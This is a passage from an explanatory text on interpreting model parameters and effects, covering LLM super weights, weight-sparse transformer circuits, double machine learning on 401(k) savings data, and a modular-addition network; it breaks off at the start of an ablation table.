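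Later layers receive the spike because a transformer adds each layer's output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Once layer 2 adds a huge number to entry 3968, that number stays the same size through the rest of the network. Zeroing the super weight shrinks the number by 75 per cent and drastically changes the model's output.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
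|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.2 | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| Super weight zeroed, spike put back by hand | 50.1 | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight. In the last row, restoring the spike recovers about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, but the perplexity is still more than 100 times the original, so the spike is only part of the explanation. The super weight acts on every token, and restoring one spike doesn't repair its effect on the other tokens.

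Without its super weight, the model gives very common tokens more probability. "The" becomes roughly twice as likely, a full stop about five times and a comma about ten times. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent, but with the super weight removed, the most likely next token is "the", at 9 per cent.

### Why a model would depend on a spike

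Much of the later research connects these spikes to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention although it carries little information. The α's in an attention head must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant to that head. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes one account, in which the sink absorbs the surplus attention and adds almost nothing to the head's output.

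*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how a spike could help to create an attention sink. If one entry of a token's vector is hundreds of times larger than the others, the normalisation step before attention leaves that entry dominant and shrinks the rest towards zero, so the vector is nearly the same whatever the text. Attention heads can then learn to recognise this vector.

Other researchers have identified the same part of the network in different ways. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces the first token's spike in a Llama-2 model to hidden unit 7890 in layer 1, and Yu and colleagues' super weight for Llama-2-7B is in column 7890 of the same layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) looks one step earlier and finds that the spike appears once a single entry of the vector entering the feed-forward part is extreme enough.

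However, the importance of a single weight depends partly on the coordinates used to represent the network. In Llama-7B, the vectors passed between layers have 4,096 entries. A typical rotation of the kind Li and Shen use would spread the one large weight in column 7003 over all 4,096 rows, with each entry about 1/64 of its size. The rotated network would compute exactly the same function, but zeroing any one of these entries would do little harm. The whole column, which contains all the output weights of hidden unit 7003, would matter as much as before.

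So the claim that holds in any coordinates is about one hidden unit's output. It can be stated in terms of a single weight because training produced spikes that line up with single entries. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* supports the view that this alignment comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, rather than the architecture. Common optimisers set a separate step size for every weight, so their updates depend on how the network is rotated.

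### The 2026 replication

Yu and colleagues located their super weights with one prompt each, which left open whether other texts would give different results. In July 2026 Subramanian and colleagues checked this on OLMo-1B, a small open model, with 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Nine positions in the down projections were among the largest spikes in every passage, and the next most frequent position was among them in 63 per cent of passages. The nine recurring spikes therefore don't depend on the particular text. But Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so a weight that spikes every time is not necessarily essential to the model.

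Next they zeroed the super weights in five models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6 | 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3 | 60.5 |
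| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8 | 25.1 |

OLMo-7B lost its ability to predict text but still answered most of the questions. The test only requires the model to pick the most probable of four given answers, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a model can still do this when it can no longer write. They zeroed only two of the four positions that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B. They also credit the Llama-3-8B coordinates to the original paper, but that model is not in the paper's list or in *the super weight*, a summary by Apple, where most of the original team worked. These discrepancies are small compared with a 4,400-fold rise in perplexity from zeroing two weights.

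### Absent, or missed by the search

In five more models, the researchers deleted weights chosen by size alone, and the deletions had no effect. Perplexity in Llama-3.2-1B, for example, stayed at 11.96. They conclude that the super-weight effect does not occur in all language models.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is a super weight. Yu and colleagues had already deleted weights larger than the super weight from Llama-7B with little effect. Rescaling a hidden unit changes the size of its weights without changing the effect of zeroing any one of them. The results also suggest that the search method matters, since Llama-3-8B collapsed when the weights found by the spike search were removed, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the same family and with the same number of parameters, was unharmed by removing weights chosen by size.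 The next step is to run the spike search on all five models.

*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) provides better evidence that some models may lack super weights. Wesel ran the spike search on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Every model had spikes and candidate weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel zeroed the candidates. It had three critical weights, each in a different expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified those experts as among the very few that play a pivotal role in such models.

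Wesel suggests that most of these models distribute computation too evenly for one weight to become indispensable, and that Qwen3-MoE lets its experts specialise more. This explanation is untested, and the search was incomplete. After the candidates were removed, spikes remained on only one side of the down projection, and the rule needs spikes on both sides to identify a weight. The remaining spikes may come from another matrix. Proving that a model has no super weight would require zeroing every weight in turn, which would take more than 200 years for seven billion weights at one second per test.

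### Training only the important weights

Subramanian and colleagues tried to teach OLMo-1B a task by training only its super weights, and the model got worse. It scored 61 per cent on ARC-Easy before any extra training. They then trained between 100 and 8,192 super weights, with the rest of the model frozen, and accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, no better than guessing, however many they trained. Also training the weights next to each one in the matrix, up to 36,864 weights in all, didn't help.

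A control experiment suggests that training so few weights did not cause the poor result. Training 4,096 randomly chosen positions in the same down projections raised accuracy to 64 per cent. Accuracy reached 67 per cent with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction spread over entire matrices. LoRA was applied to the attention matrices, so the model learned the task without any change to its super weights.

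The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. A weight's gradient, which is used to update it, is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. At a super weight that activation is huge, so a small change to the weight has a large effect on the output. This produces large errors, which lead to more large changes. The surrounding weights are frozen, so they can't compensate. The trained weights moved by 8 per cent of their value on average, and some by as much as 31 per cent.

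The random control is a single run on one model, and all the training used the same step size, so a smaller one might have avoided the collapse. The paper also describes the trained weights inconsistently, in one place as the largest ones and in another as the spike-based positions of Yu and colleagues. The second description can't cover all of them, because Yu and colleagues list only two positions for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, and the smallest experiment trained 100. Most of the trained weights were probably large but not on that list. The experiment shows that training only a model's outlying weights can harm it, but it is weaker evidence about the few weights known to be critical.

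### Being necessary, being trainable and having a meaning

People who call a weight important often confuse three properties. A weight is necessary if the model fails without it. It is useful to train if changing it alone improves the model at some task. It is interpretable if someone can describe what it contributes and on which inputs, and that description stays accurate on new text.

The OLMo experiments tentatively suggest that a weight can be necessary without being useful to train, and the reverse. Models need their super weights, but training a set of outlying weights meant to capture them made the model worse. Training weights at random positions helped, although a model can usually lose a random scattering of weights without much harm.

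Researchers know quite a lot about what the super weight in Llama-7B does, but it is harder to say whether it has a meaning. It writes a very large number into entry 3968, helps keep common words from taking over the output, and probably supports attention sinks. That number is the same size whatever the prompt, so it carries almost no information about the text, and nobody could learn anything about English or the world from the weight's value. The Apgar coefficient, by contrast, described sick newborns and could be checked against new ones.

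Zeroing a weight tests only whether the network depends on it. If the effect is large, researchers still have to find out what the weight does.

### Networks with most of their weights forced to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained networks in a way meant to make single weights easier to interpret. They started from the idea that ordinary networks are hard to interpret because each concept is spread across many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Giving each unit only a few connections would limit both.

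"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" describes small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest entries in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This sparsity also removes much of the freedom to rotate the vectors between layers, because most rotations would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

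To test the networks, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other unit frozen at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They also compared sparse models with dense models, which have no limit on their non-zero weights. When the two kinds of model had the same loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

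The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, and a reader can follow all of it. In the first feed-forward layer, one unit becomes positive for any quotation mark, and another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit as its key, to locate the mark that opened the string, and the second as its value, to copy that mark's type. The output then favours the same type. A single weight in this circuit has a meaning that can be stated in one sentence, such as "a double quotation mark raises the signal for double quotation marks".

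A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues found that it did fail on them, even with all its other units working, and that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting new failures is a test of an interpretation, much like the second year of newborn data.

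The readable circuits are still a favourable selection, because the team chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple. Working through each task by hand took about a day. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no part in this task. Only some of the units keep the same meaning on all kinds of code.

Researchers also dispute whether the model really uses these circuits. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results and presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. The method carries this risk because a search for the smallest set of units that solves a task could find a shortcut that the full network doesn't take. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing units at their average is an imperfect check. The failures on long lists occurred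 in the full model, which is some evidence that it uses the bracket circuit, but they don't show whether it uses the others.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging it while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but the team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect that sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones, and so that nobody will build a leading model this way. To partly get around this, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed which mark the dense model produced, though they describe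 this work as preliminary.

### Testing whether a weight has a meaning

To find a circuit, researchers first pick a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start instead with a weight and ask whether they can describe when it matters, across all the text a model was trained on. They set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads the passages around those tokens and proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

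Each rule is scored by zeroing the weight and then restoring it only at the tokens where the rule applies. If zeroing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it at those tokens leaves an increase of only 0.00004, the rule has recovered 90 per cent of the effect. A second test restores the weight at all the other tokens instead, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passes if it applies to at most half of all tokens, and if restoring the weight recovers at least 75 per cent of the effect in the first test and at most 25 per cent in the second. The strictest version repeats the scoring on ten fresh samples of text.

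By that standard, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights sampled in a model from Gao and colleagues had a reliable description. In two models with the same design, trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6 per cent for the sparse one and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. For the smallest dense Pythia model, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The percentages depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same. Some weights may have lacked a reliable description only because the rules could refer to nearby tokens but not to ideas, such as whether a phrase is about a person.

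The rule about *import* and *from*, which came from this study, recovered all of its weight's effect, a 0.00042 increase in loss. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B, which has no clear description, raised the loss by about 5.4, more than 12,000 times as much, although the models and texts were different.

Even that description is incomplete. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Almost no weight in a dense model meets even this standard, so some researchers instead try to interpret components that each combine many weights.

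## Average effects in place of coefficients, in a study of retirement saving

Economists often use flexible models to estimate a single number without looking at the models' parameters. A well-known example concerns the 401(k), an American retirement plan that people can join only if their employer offers one. Savers deduct their contributions from taxable income, and the investments earn tax-free interest. The plans appeared in the early 1980s as an incentive to save, and economists wanted to know whether access to one made households wealthier.

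Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) studied the question in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, using data from a 1991 government survey. The sample contains 9,915 households, according to *ddml* (2023), a guide to software for this kind of analysis. The outcome is net financial assets, meaning savings and investments minus all debts except the mortgage. Eligible households had $19,559 more on average than the others, with a standard error of $1,413.

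That gap can't all be due to the plans, because firms that offer them tend to employ better-off people. *Double Machine Learning with 401(k) Data*, an online tutorial, reports that the eligible 37 per cent of households earned $15,368 more than the rest. Chernozhukov and colleagues rely on an argument by Poterba, Venti and Wise that, when the plans were new, people chose jobs for the pay and other conditions and hardly considered the 401(k). If so, eligibility is as good as random among households with the same income and similar circumstances. Chernozhukov's team adjusted for income, age, family size, education, marital status, home ownership, whether the household had two earners, and whether it had each of two other kinds of pension arrangement.

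### Defining the number before choosing a model

A conventional analyst would write down a regression and report the coefficient on eligibility. Hines, Dukes and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions*, object that the meaning of the coefficient then depends on which regression the analyst happened to select. They recommend starting from the estimand instead. Let Y be assets, let D be 1 for eligible households and 0 for the others, and let X stand for all the adjustment variables. The average treatment effect is

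θ = E[ E(Y | D = 1, X) − E(Y | D = 0, X) ]

θ is the difference in expected assets between eligible and ineligible households with the same characteristics, averaged over the characteristics of all households. This definition doesn't depend on the model of Y, although a bad model will give a bad estimate of θ.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also use a second definition, which assumes that eligibility adds the same amount to every household's assets:

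Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

Here g and m can be functions of any shape, and U and V are the parts of assets and eligibility that the characteristics can't predict. This is called a partially linear model. Its only coefficient with a meaning is θ, and the analyst can estimate g and m with any learning method.

### Regressing residuals on residuals

The obvious approach of training a model for g, subtracting its predictions from Y, and regressing the remainder on D works badly. Flexible methods shrink or smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, and the resulting errors carry over into the estimated effect. If the predictions of g were $1,000 too low for every household, the estimated effect of eligibility would be $1,000 too high.

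Debiased machine learning, the method that Chernozhukov and colleagues propose, adds a second prediction problem. The version closest to ordinary regression has four steps.

1. Divide the households at random into, say, five groups, called folds.
2. Using four folds, train one model to predict assets from X and another to predict eligibility from X.
3. In the fifth fold, subtract both predictions from the actual values to get two residuals for each household. Repeat until every fold has had its turn.
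4. Regress the asset residuals on the eligibility residuals.

If ℓ̂ is the fitted model for assets and m̂ the fitted model for eligibility, the estimate is

θ̂ = Σ (Dᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))(Yᵢ − ℓ̂(Xᵢ)) / Σ (Dᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))²

To see why errors in the two models do so little damage, suppose that ℓ̂ is too high by a(X) and m̂ is too high by b(X). The residuals are then θV + U − a and V − b. When we multiply them and average over many households, every term that contains a single V or U vanishes, because V and U average zero whatever the characteristics. With σ² for the variance of V, the estimate approaches

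(θσ² + E[ab]) / (σ² + E[b²])

Each error appears only multiplied by the other or by itself, and the product of two small numbers is very small. In an example where the true effect is $9,000 and σ² is 0.2, every asset prediction is wrong by $1,000 and every predicted probability of eligibility by 0.05. The estimate is then about $140 too high if the two errors have the same sign, and about $360 too low if they have opposite signs.

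Slow learners are good enough for the same reason. The error of a typical machine-learning method shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the sample size. But if both errors shrink faster than one over the fourth root, their product shrinks faster than one over the square root, so it eventually becomes negligible beside the sampling error. For 9,915 households, one over the fourth root is about 0.1 and one over the square root is about 0.01.

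The separate folds deal with overfitting. In the extreme case, a model that had memorised every household's assets would leave asset residuals of zero, so the estimated effect would also be zero. The folds prevent this because each model makes predictions only for households it was not fitted to. The random division into folds adds some noise, so Chernozhukov and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 different divisions, took the median estimate, and enlarged the standard errors to allow for the variation.

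The average treatment effect needs a slightly different formula, with the same cancellation. For each household, the analyst predicts assets with and without eligibility and takes the difference. She then corrects that difference using the household's residual divided by the estimated probability of its actual eligibility status.

### Seven sets of models and two definitions

The researchers used five learning methods: the lasso, a single decision tree, a random forest, boosting and a neural network. They also tried a weighted average of four of these ("ensemble") and a combination that used the most accurate method for each prediction ("best"). These are the five-fold estimates in dollars, with standard errors in brackets.

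| Learning method | Same effect for every household | Effect may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 8,187 (1,558) | 7,170 (1,398) |
| Single tree | 8,871 (1,418) | 7,993 (1,236) |
| Random forest | 9,247 (1,328) | 8,105 (1,299) |
| Boosting | 9,110 (1,328) | 7,713 (1,177) |
| Neural network | 9,038 (1,355) | 7,788 (1,293) |
| Ensemble | 9,166 (1,310) | 7,839 (1,148) |
| Best | 9,215 (1,312) | 7,753 (1,294) |

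All the estimates are less than half the raw gap of $19,559. The estimates in each column differ by at most about $1,100, and by at most $400 if we leave out the lasso. These models can be compared on θ but not coefficient by coefficient, because a decision tree and a neural network have no parameters in common.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks next to the standard errors, because all seven estimates come from the same sample of households. They should differ by much less than a standard error, and all except the lasso estimate do. Chernozhukov and colleagues suspect that the lasso, a linear model, sometimes has to extrapolate to households outside the range of its training data. The lasso estimate also depends on how the model is set up. *Double Machine Learning*, a chapter of an Oxford course, applies the lasso to the same question and gets $8,722, with a standard error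 of $1,299.

The neural network is also tiny, with eight hidden neurons and so only about 90 parameters. The researchers tried deep learning too and got similar results with some settings, but they ran into problems with stability and computation and left those results out.

For the same learning method, estimates differ between columns by roughly $900 to $1,500, more than most differences within a column. So the choice of question mattered more here than the choice of model.

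### Cases where the choice of model matters

The cancellation fails when the models are poor, or poor in the same way. In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) warn that reasonable-looking learners can lead to substantively different conclusions. Their example is a study by Dube and colleagues of how much faster workers take up a task when it pays more on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The analyst has to adjust for what the task involves, which is described partly in free text, and the estimates varied enough between learners to change the economic conclusion. In the 401(k) survey too, *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) finds that estimates remain somewhat sensitive to the learner when the outcome is participation in an individual retirement account.

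Chernozhukov and Shi (2026), in *Pragmatic Deeply Debiased ML*, offer a way to check for this. They train another model to predict the first asset model's residuals. If it succeeds, the first model missed a pattern. They then use separate households to estimate how much that pattern has biased θ, and subtract the result. On the 401(k) data, with extreme assets capped, the correction raised an estimate based on simple linear and logistic models by $1,849 or $2,808, depending on how they searched for the pattern. For an estimate based on random forests, the same two corrections were $54 and −$113, against a standard error of $987, so the forests had evidently missed little that this check could detect.

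But a small correction doesn't guarantee a valid standard error. In one set of Chernozhukov and Shi's simulations with boosting, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect only 84.5 per cent of the time, with or without the correction. Coverage rose to about 95 per cent only when they widened the intervals by an assumed allowance for the remaining bias.

An experiment gives more protection, because one of the two errors is almost zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues also analysed a trial in Pennsylvania that randomly offered some unemployed people a cash bonus for finding a job quickly. Chance alone decided who got the offer, so the researchers did not need to learn the probability of an offer from the data. The estimated reduction in time out of work ranged only from 7 to 8 per cent.

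### A coefficient that survives a wrong model

The first column of the table assumes that eligibility has the same effect on every household, which is hard to believe. Vansteelandt and Dukes (2020), in *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*, show that such a coefficient can still mean something. They define it as

θ = E[Cov(D, Y | X)] / E[Var(D | X)]

which is the quantity that the regression of residuals on residuals estimates. If the partially linear model is right, this equals its coefficient. If the model is wrong, the formula still has a definite value, which summarises how D and Y are related among people with the same X. The analyst keeps the coefficient as a summary and drops the claim that the world follows the equation, which is why they call the method assumption-lean.

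For a yes-or-no exposure, the summary is a weighted average of the effects at different values of the characteristics X. If people with a given X have probability π of exposure, their weight is π(1 − π). This is 0.25 when the probability is 50 per cent, 0.09 when it is 10 per cent and about 0.01 when it is 1 per cent. People who were almost certain to be exposed or unexposed get little weight because the data contain few similar people with the opposite exposure.

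These weights probably explain why the two columns of the table differ. Poorer households were less likely to be eligible, so they get less weight in the first column than in the second. If the plans had a smaller effect on those households, the first column should be higher, which it is.

Ordinary least squares doesn't have this property. Vansteelandt and Dukes show that when the linear model is wrong, its coefficient generally converges to a weighted average of effects plus a second term unrelated to the exposure's effect. The standard error also has to allow for the model being wrong. In simulations with 50 people, intervals that assumed the partially linear model was correct covered the target 87.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.9 per cent for the assumption-lean intervals.

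The definition also applies to the logistic regression for the newborns. The log-odds of death given all the measurements take the place of Y, and the Apgar coefficient summarizes how those log-odds vary with the score, even if the true relation is curved.

### Average slopes and partial dependence

*Model-free Methods for Event History Analysis and Efficient Adjustment* (Christgau, 2024) describes another way to generalise a coefficient, the average partial effect, also called the average derivative. It is the slope of the expected outcome with respect to one input, calculated at each person's actual values and then averaged. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the average derivative is again the coefficient.

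An analyst can apply the same definition to a trained network. For example, the network f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x) has a slope of 6 when x is positive and 0 when x is negative. If half the inputs are positive, the average derivative is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. Rescaling the weights to give 6 · ReLU(x) or 1 · ReLU(6x) doesn't change the slope at any input, so the average is still 3. The slopes have a standard deviation of 3, so an average estimated from 900 randomly drawn inputs has a standard error of 3/√900 = 0.1.

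The average derivative depends on the population of inputs. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 3, three quarters of the inputs are positive and the average derivative is 4.5. The least-squares slope over the same inputs is about 5.1. Both are legitimate summaries of the curve, and they differ because they weight its parts differently. Christgau thinks that the average derivative arguably has the more direct causal interpretation, but that estimates of the covariance summary may be better behaved.

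Partial dependence gives a whole curve instead of one number. To find its height at a value v, set the chosen input to v for every case, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, zᵢ)

where zᵢ stands for the other inputs of case i. The curve for the school grades in the first section was a different kind of average, because it used only students who really had the grade in question.

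Setting an input to the same value for everyone can create cases that don't exist. A partial dependence curve for birthweight would use a prediction for a baby born three months early who weighs four kilograms. The training data don't determine what a model predicts for such a baby. If two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, the functions x₁, x₂ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ give the same output in every observed case. But their partial dependence curves for x₁ have slopes of 1, 0 and 6, and their average derivatives with respect to x₁ have the same three values.

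Regressing residuals on residuals handles this example better. If x₂ predicts x₁ perfectly, the residuals of x₁ are all zero, and the formula divides by zero. The method is right to give no answer here, because the data don't contain one. When the inputs are strongly but not perfectly correlated, it gives an answer with a large standard error. An analyst who prefers partial dependence can at least restrict the curve to combinations close to real cases, though the curve then describes fewer of them.

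### Importance across all good models

The gene deletions in the cancer study showed that a variable can be essential to one model and unnecessary to another that predicts just as well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, 2019) respond to this Rashomon effect by reporting a range. They measure how much one model relies on a variable by shuffling its values among the cases and dividing the error after shuffling by the error before. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the variable. They then look for the lowest and highest ratios among all models of a chosen type whose error is close to the best.

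Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, each with a variance of 1, and that the outcome is 2x₁ plus noise with a variance of 1. Every model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose coefficients add up to 2 has an expected squared error of 1. Shuffling x₁ changes the error to 1 + 2β₁², so the ratio of the new error to the old is 1 for the coefficients (0, 2), 3 for (1, 1) and 9 for (2, 0). If we allow no negative coefficients, the ratio ranges from 1 to 9, so a good model might rely on x₁ heavily or not at all. If the range were 4 to 9, every good model would rely on x₁.

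Fisher and colleagues applied the method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to study how much models that predict reoffending rely on race and sex. One attraction is that researchers can use the range to learn something about a secret commercial model, provided that the model is of the chosen type and predicts well.

The range depends on what counts as "close to the best" and on which models are allowed. Shuffling also creates impossible cases, as partial dependence does. With large neural networks, nobody can search all the good ones. A researcher can retrain with a few dozen seeds, but the range across those networks will usually be too narrow.

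### Opposite effects and missing variables

An average effect can be zero even when every individual effect is nonzero. The function |x| has a slope of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its average derivative is zero if the inputs are evenly split between the two. Critics of average effects rightly point this out, and the usual response is to estimate the effect separately in groups chosen beforehand. *Long Story Short* (2021) does this for the 401(k) data and finds effects from about $4,000 in the poorest quarter of households to almost $18,000 in the richest. The overall average of about $8,000 describes neither group well. Half of all households in the survey had net financial assets of less than about $1,500, according to the online tutorial.

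Each group's effect is still an average and can hide further differences within the group. Estimates for smaller groups also have larger standard errors. An analyst who tries many groupings will find some striking differences by chance.

A more serious problem for the 401(k) study is that firms offering the plans may differ from other firms in ways the survey didn't record. Many employers add their own money to the plan, up to 5 per cent of salary. If generous employers also attract careful savers, some of the estimated effect comes from the savers' habits rather than the plan. Agreement between the learning methods doesn't rule this out, since they all adjusted for the same variables and would share the bias, and surveying more households wouldn't remove it.

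An analyst can calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to overturn the result. *Long Story Short* starts from an estimate of $9,002 and calculates that the effect would remain statistically distinguishable from zero if the factor explained less than 5.4 per cent of the remaining variation in both eligibility and assets. In a scenario based on employer contributions, the factor explains about 3 per cent of the variation in eligibility and 4 per cent in assets. The bias could then be as large as $4,196, and the effect, allowing for sampling error as well, could lie anywhere between $2,497 and $15,582. A missing factor as strong as income could overturn the result. *Long Story Short* argues that no feature of a firm is likely to matter that much for people's choice of job, which is reasonable but is a judgement about the labour market in the 1980s that could not have come from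 any model.

### Changing one detail in a prompt

The average derivative of a trained network measures how the network's output responds to an input, which can differ from the effect on households that the 401(k) study estimates. For example, a network could predict assets quite well from income, age and home ownership without using eligibility. Changing the eligibility input would then have no effect on its output, even if eligibility really made people richer.

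The causal problem is much easier when the question is about the network itself, because a researcher can change one word in a prompt and leave everything else alone, which she can't do with a household's employer. The estimand is the average difference in output between two versions of a prompt, over a stated population of prompts. Suppose she gives a language model 400 résumés, each once with a woman's name and once with a man's, and asks for a score out of 100. If the women's versions score 0.3 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√400 = 0.1 and the 95 per cent interval is about 0.1 to 0.5. She doesn't need a model of who applies for jobs, because she assigned the names herself.

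An, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, using five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned each candidate's apparent gender and race at random. The models generally favoured women over men with similar qualifications, but gave lower scores to Black men. At a given cut-off score, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. With 50,000 résumés in each of two groups, the standard error of such a difference would be at most about 0.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An average over race alone would have combined the disadvantage of Black men with the advantage of women.

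A name can suggest age and social class as well as gender and race. The experiment measures the combined effect of everything the name suggests, so even with random assignment it can't show which of these the model responded to. Some changes also produce prompts that make no sense, such as a medical record that describes a pregnancy and gives the patient's sex as male. The average also applies only to the résumés, instructions and five models tested, and all five models have since been superseded. Another set of job advertisements could give a different number, much as the average slope of 3 · ReLU(2x) rose from 3 to 4.5 when more of the inputs were positive.

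The results are also not direct evidence about employers. A model that scores two names equally might be used in a labour market where employers treat people with those names very differently, and detecting that would take an experiment on employers.

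## Features and circuits in a network that learned modular addition

An average effect summarises how a network's output responds to an input, but it doesn't show how the network computes that output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to learn this by looking for circuits, like the one for quotation marks, and for features, which are directions in the activations that represent recognisable properties of the input. One of their most thoroughly studied examples is a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, it gives 37 for 100 and 50.

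*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with a single layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden units, or about 227,000 weights in all. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 1,400 passes through these pairs, the network had memorised the answers but still failed on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned in the meantime.

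### Rewriting the weights as waves

The network's first matrix gives each number from 0 to 112 a vector with 128 entries. We can also read the matrix as 128 lists, each with one entry for every number from 0 to 112. For example, a list's entry for the number a might be cos(2π × 14a/113), a wave that completes 14 cycles over the 113 numbers. This list begins 1.00, 0.71, 0.01, −0.69, −1.00 and can look random until we recognize the wave. We can then describe the list by the wave's frequency and height instead of by 113 separate entries.

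Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and of sines and cosines at 56 frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each frequency the list contains. For most lists this achieves nothing, because it exchanges 113 numbers for 113 others. But in this network only six of the 56 frequencies had more than a negligible size in the first matrix, and the later parts made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that turns hidden activations into scores for the possible answers has 57,856 entries, and waves at those five frequencies reproduce it with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its size. (It is the product of two weight matrices. Nanda and colleagues treat only the product as meaningful, much as the data determined ab but not a or b in the model abx.)

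Written this way, the weights carry out an identity from school trigonometry. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is one of the five frequencies.

1. The first matrix turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which places each number on a circle.
2. The attention heads and hidden units combine these into waves that depend only on the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

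sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

and add up the results for all five frequencies.

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. With a single frequency, the right answer would score highest, but only narrowly. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five waves have equal weight, they total 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for the one that is wrong by 8.

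The fit to the identity is close but not perfect. For the cosine at frequency 14, the network computes roughly 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), whereas the identity requires the two coefficients to be equal. Most hidden units also specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula with waves of a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variation in the unit's activations.

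### What the ablations tested

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing or deleting parts of the calculation and measuring the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
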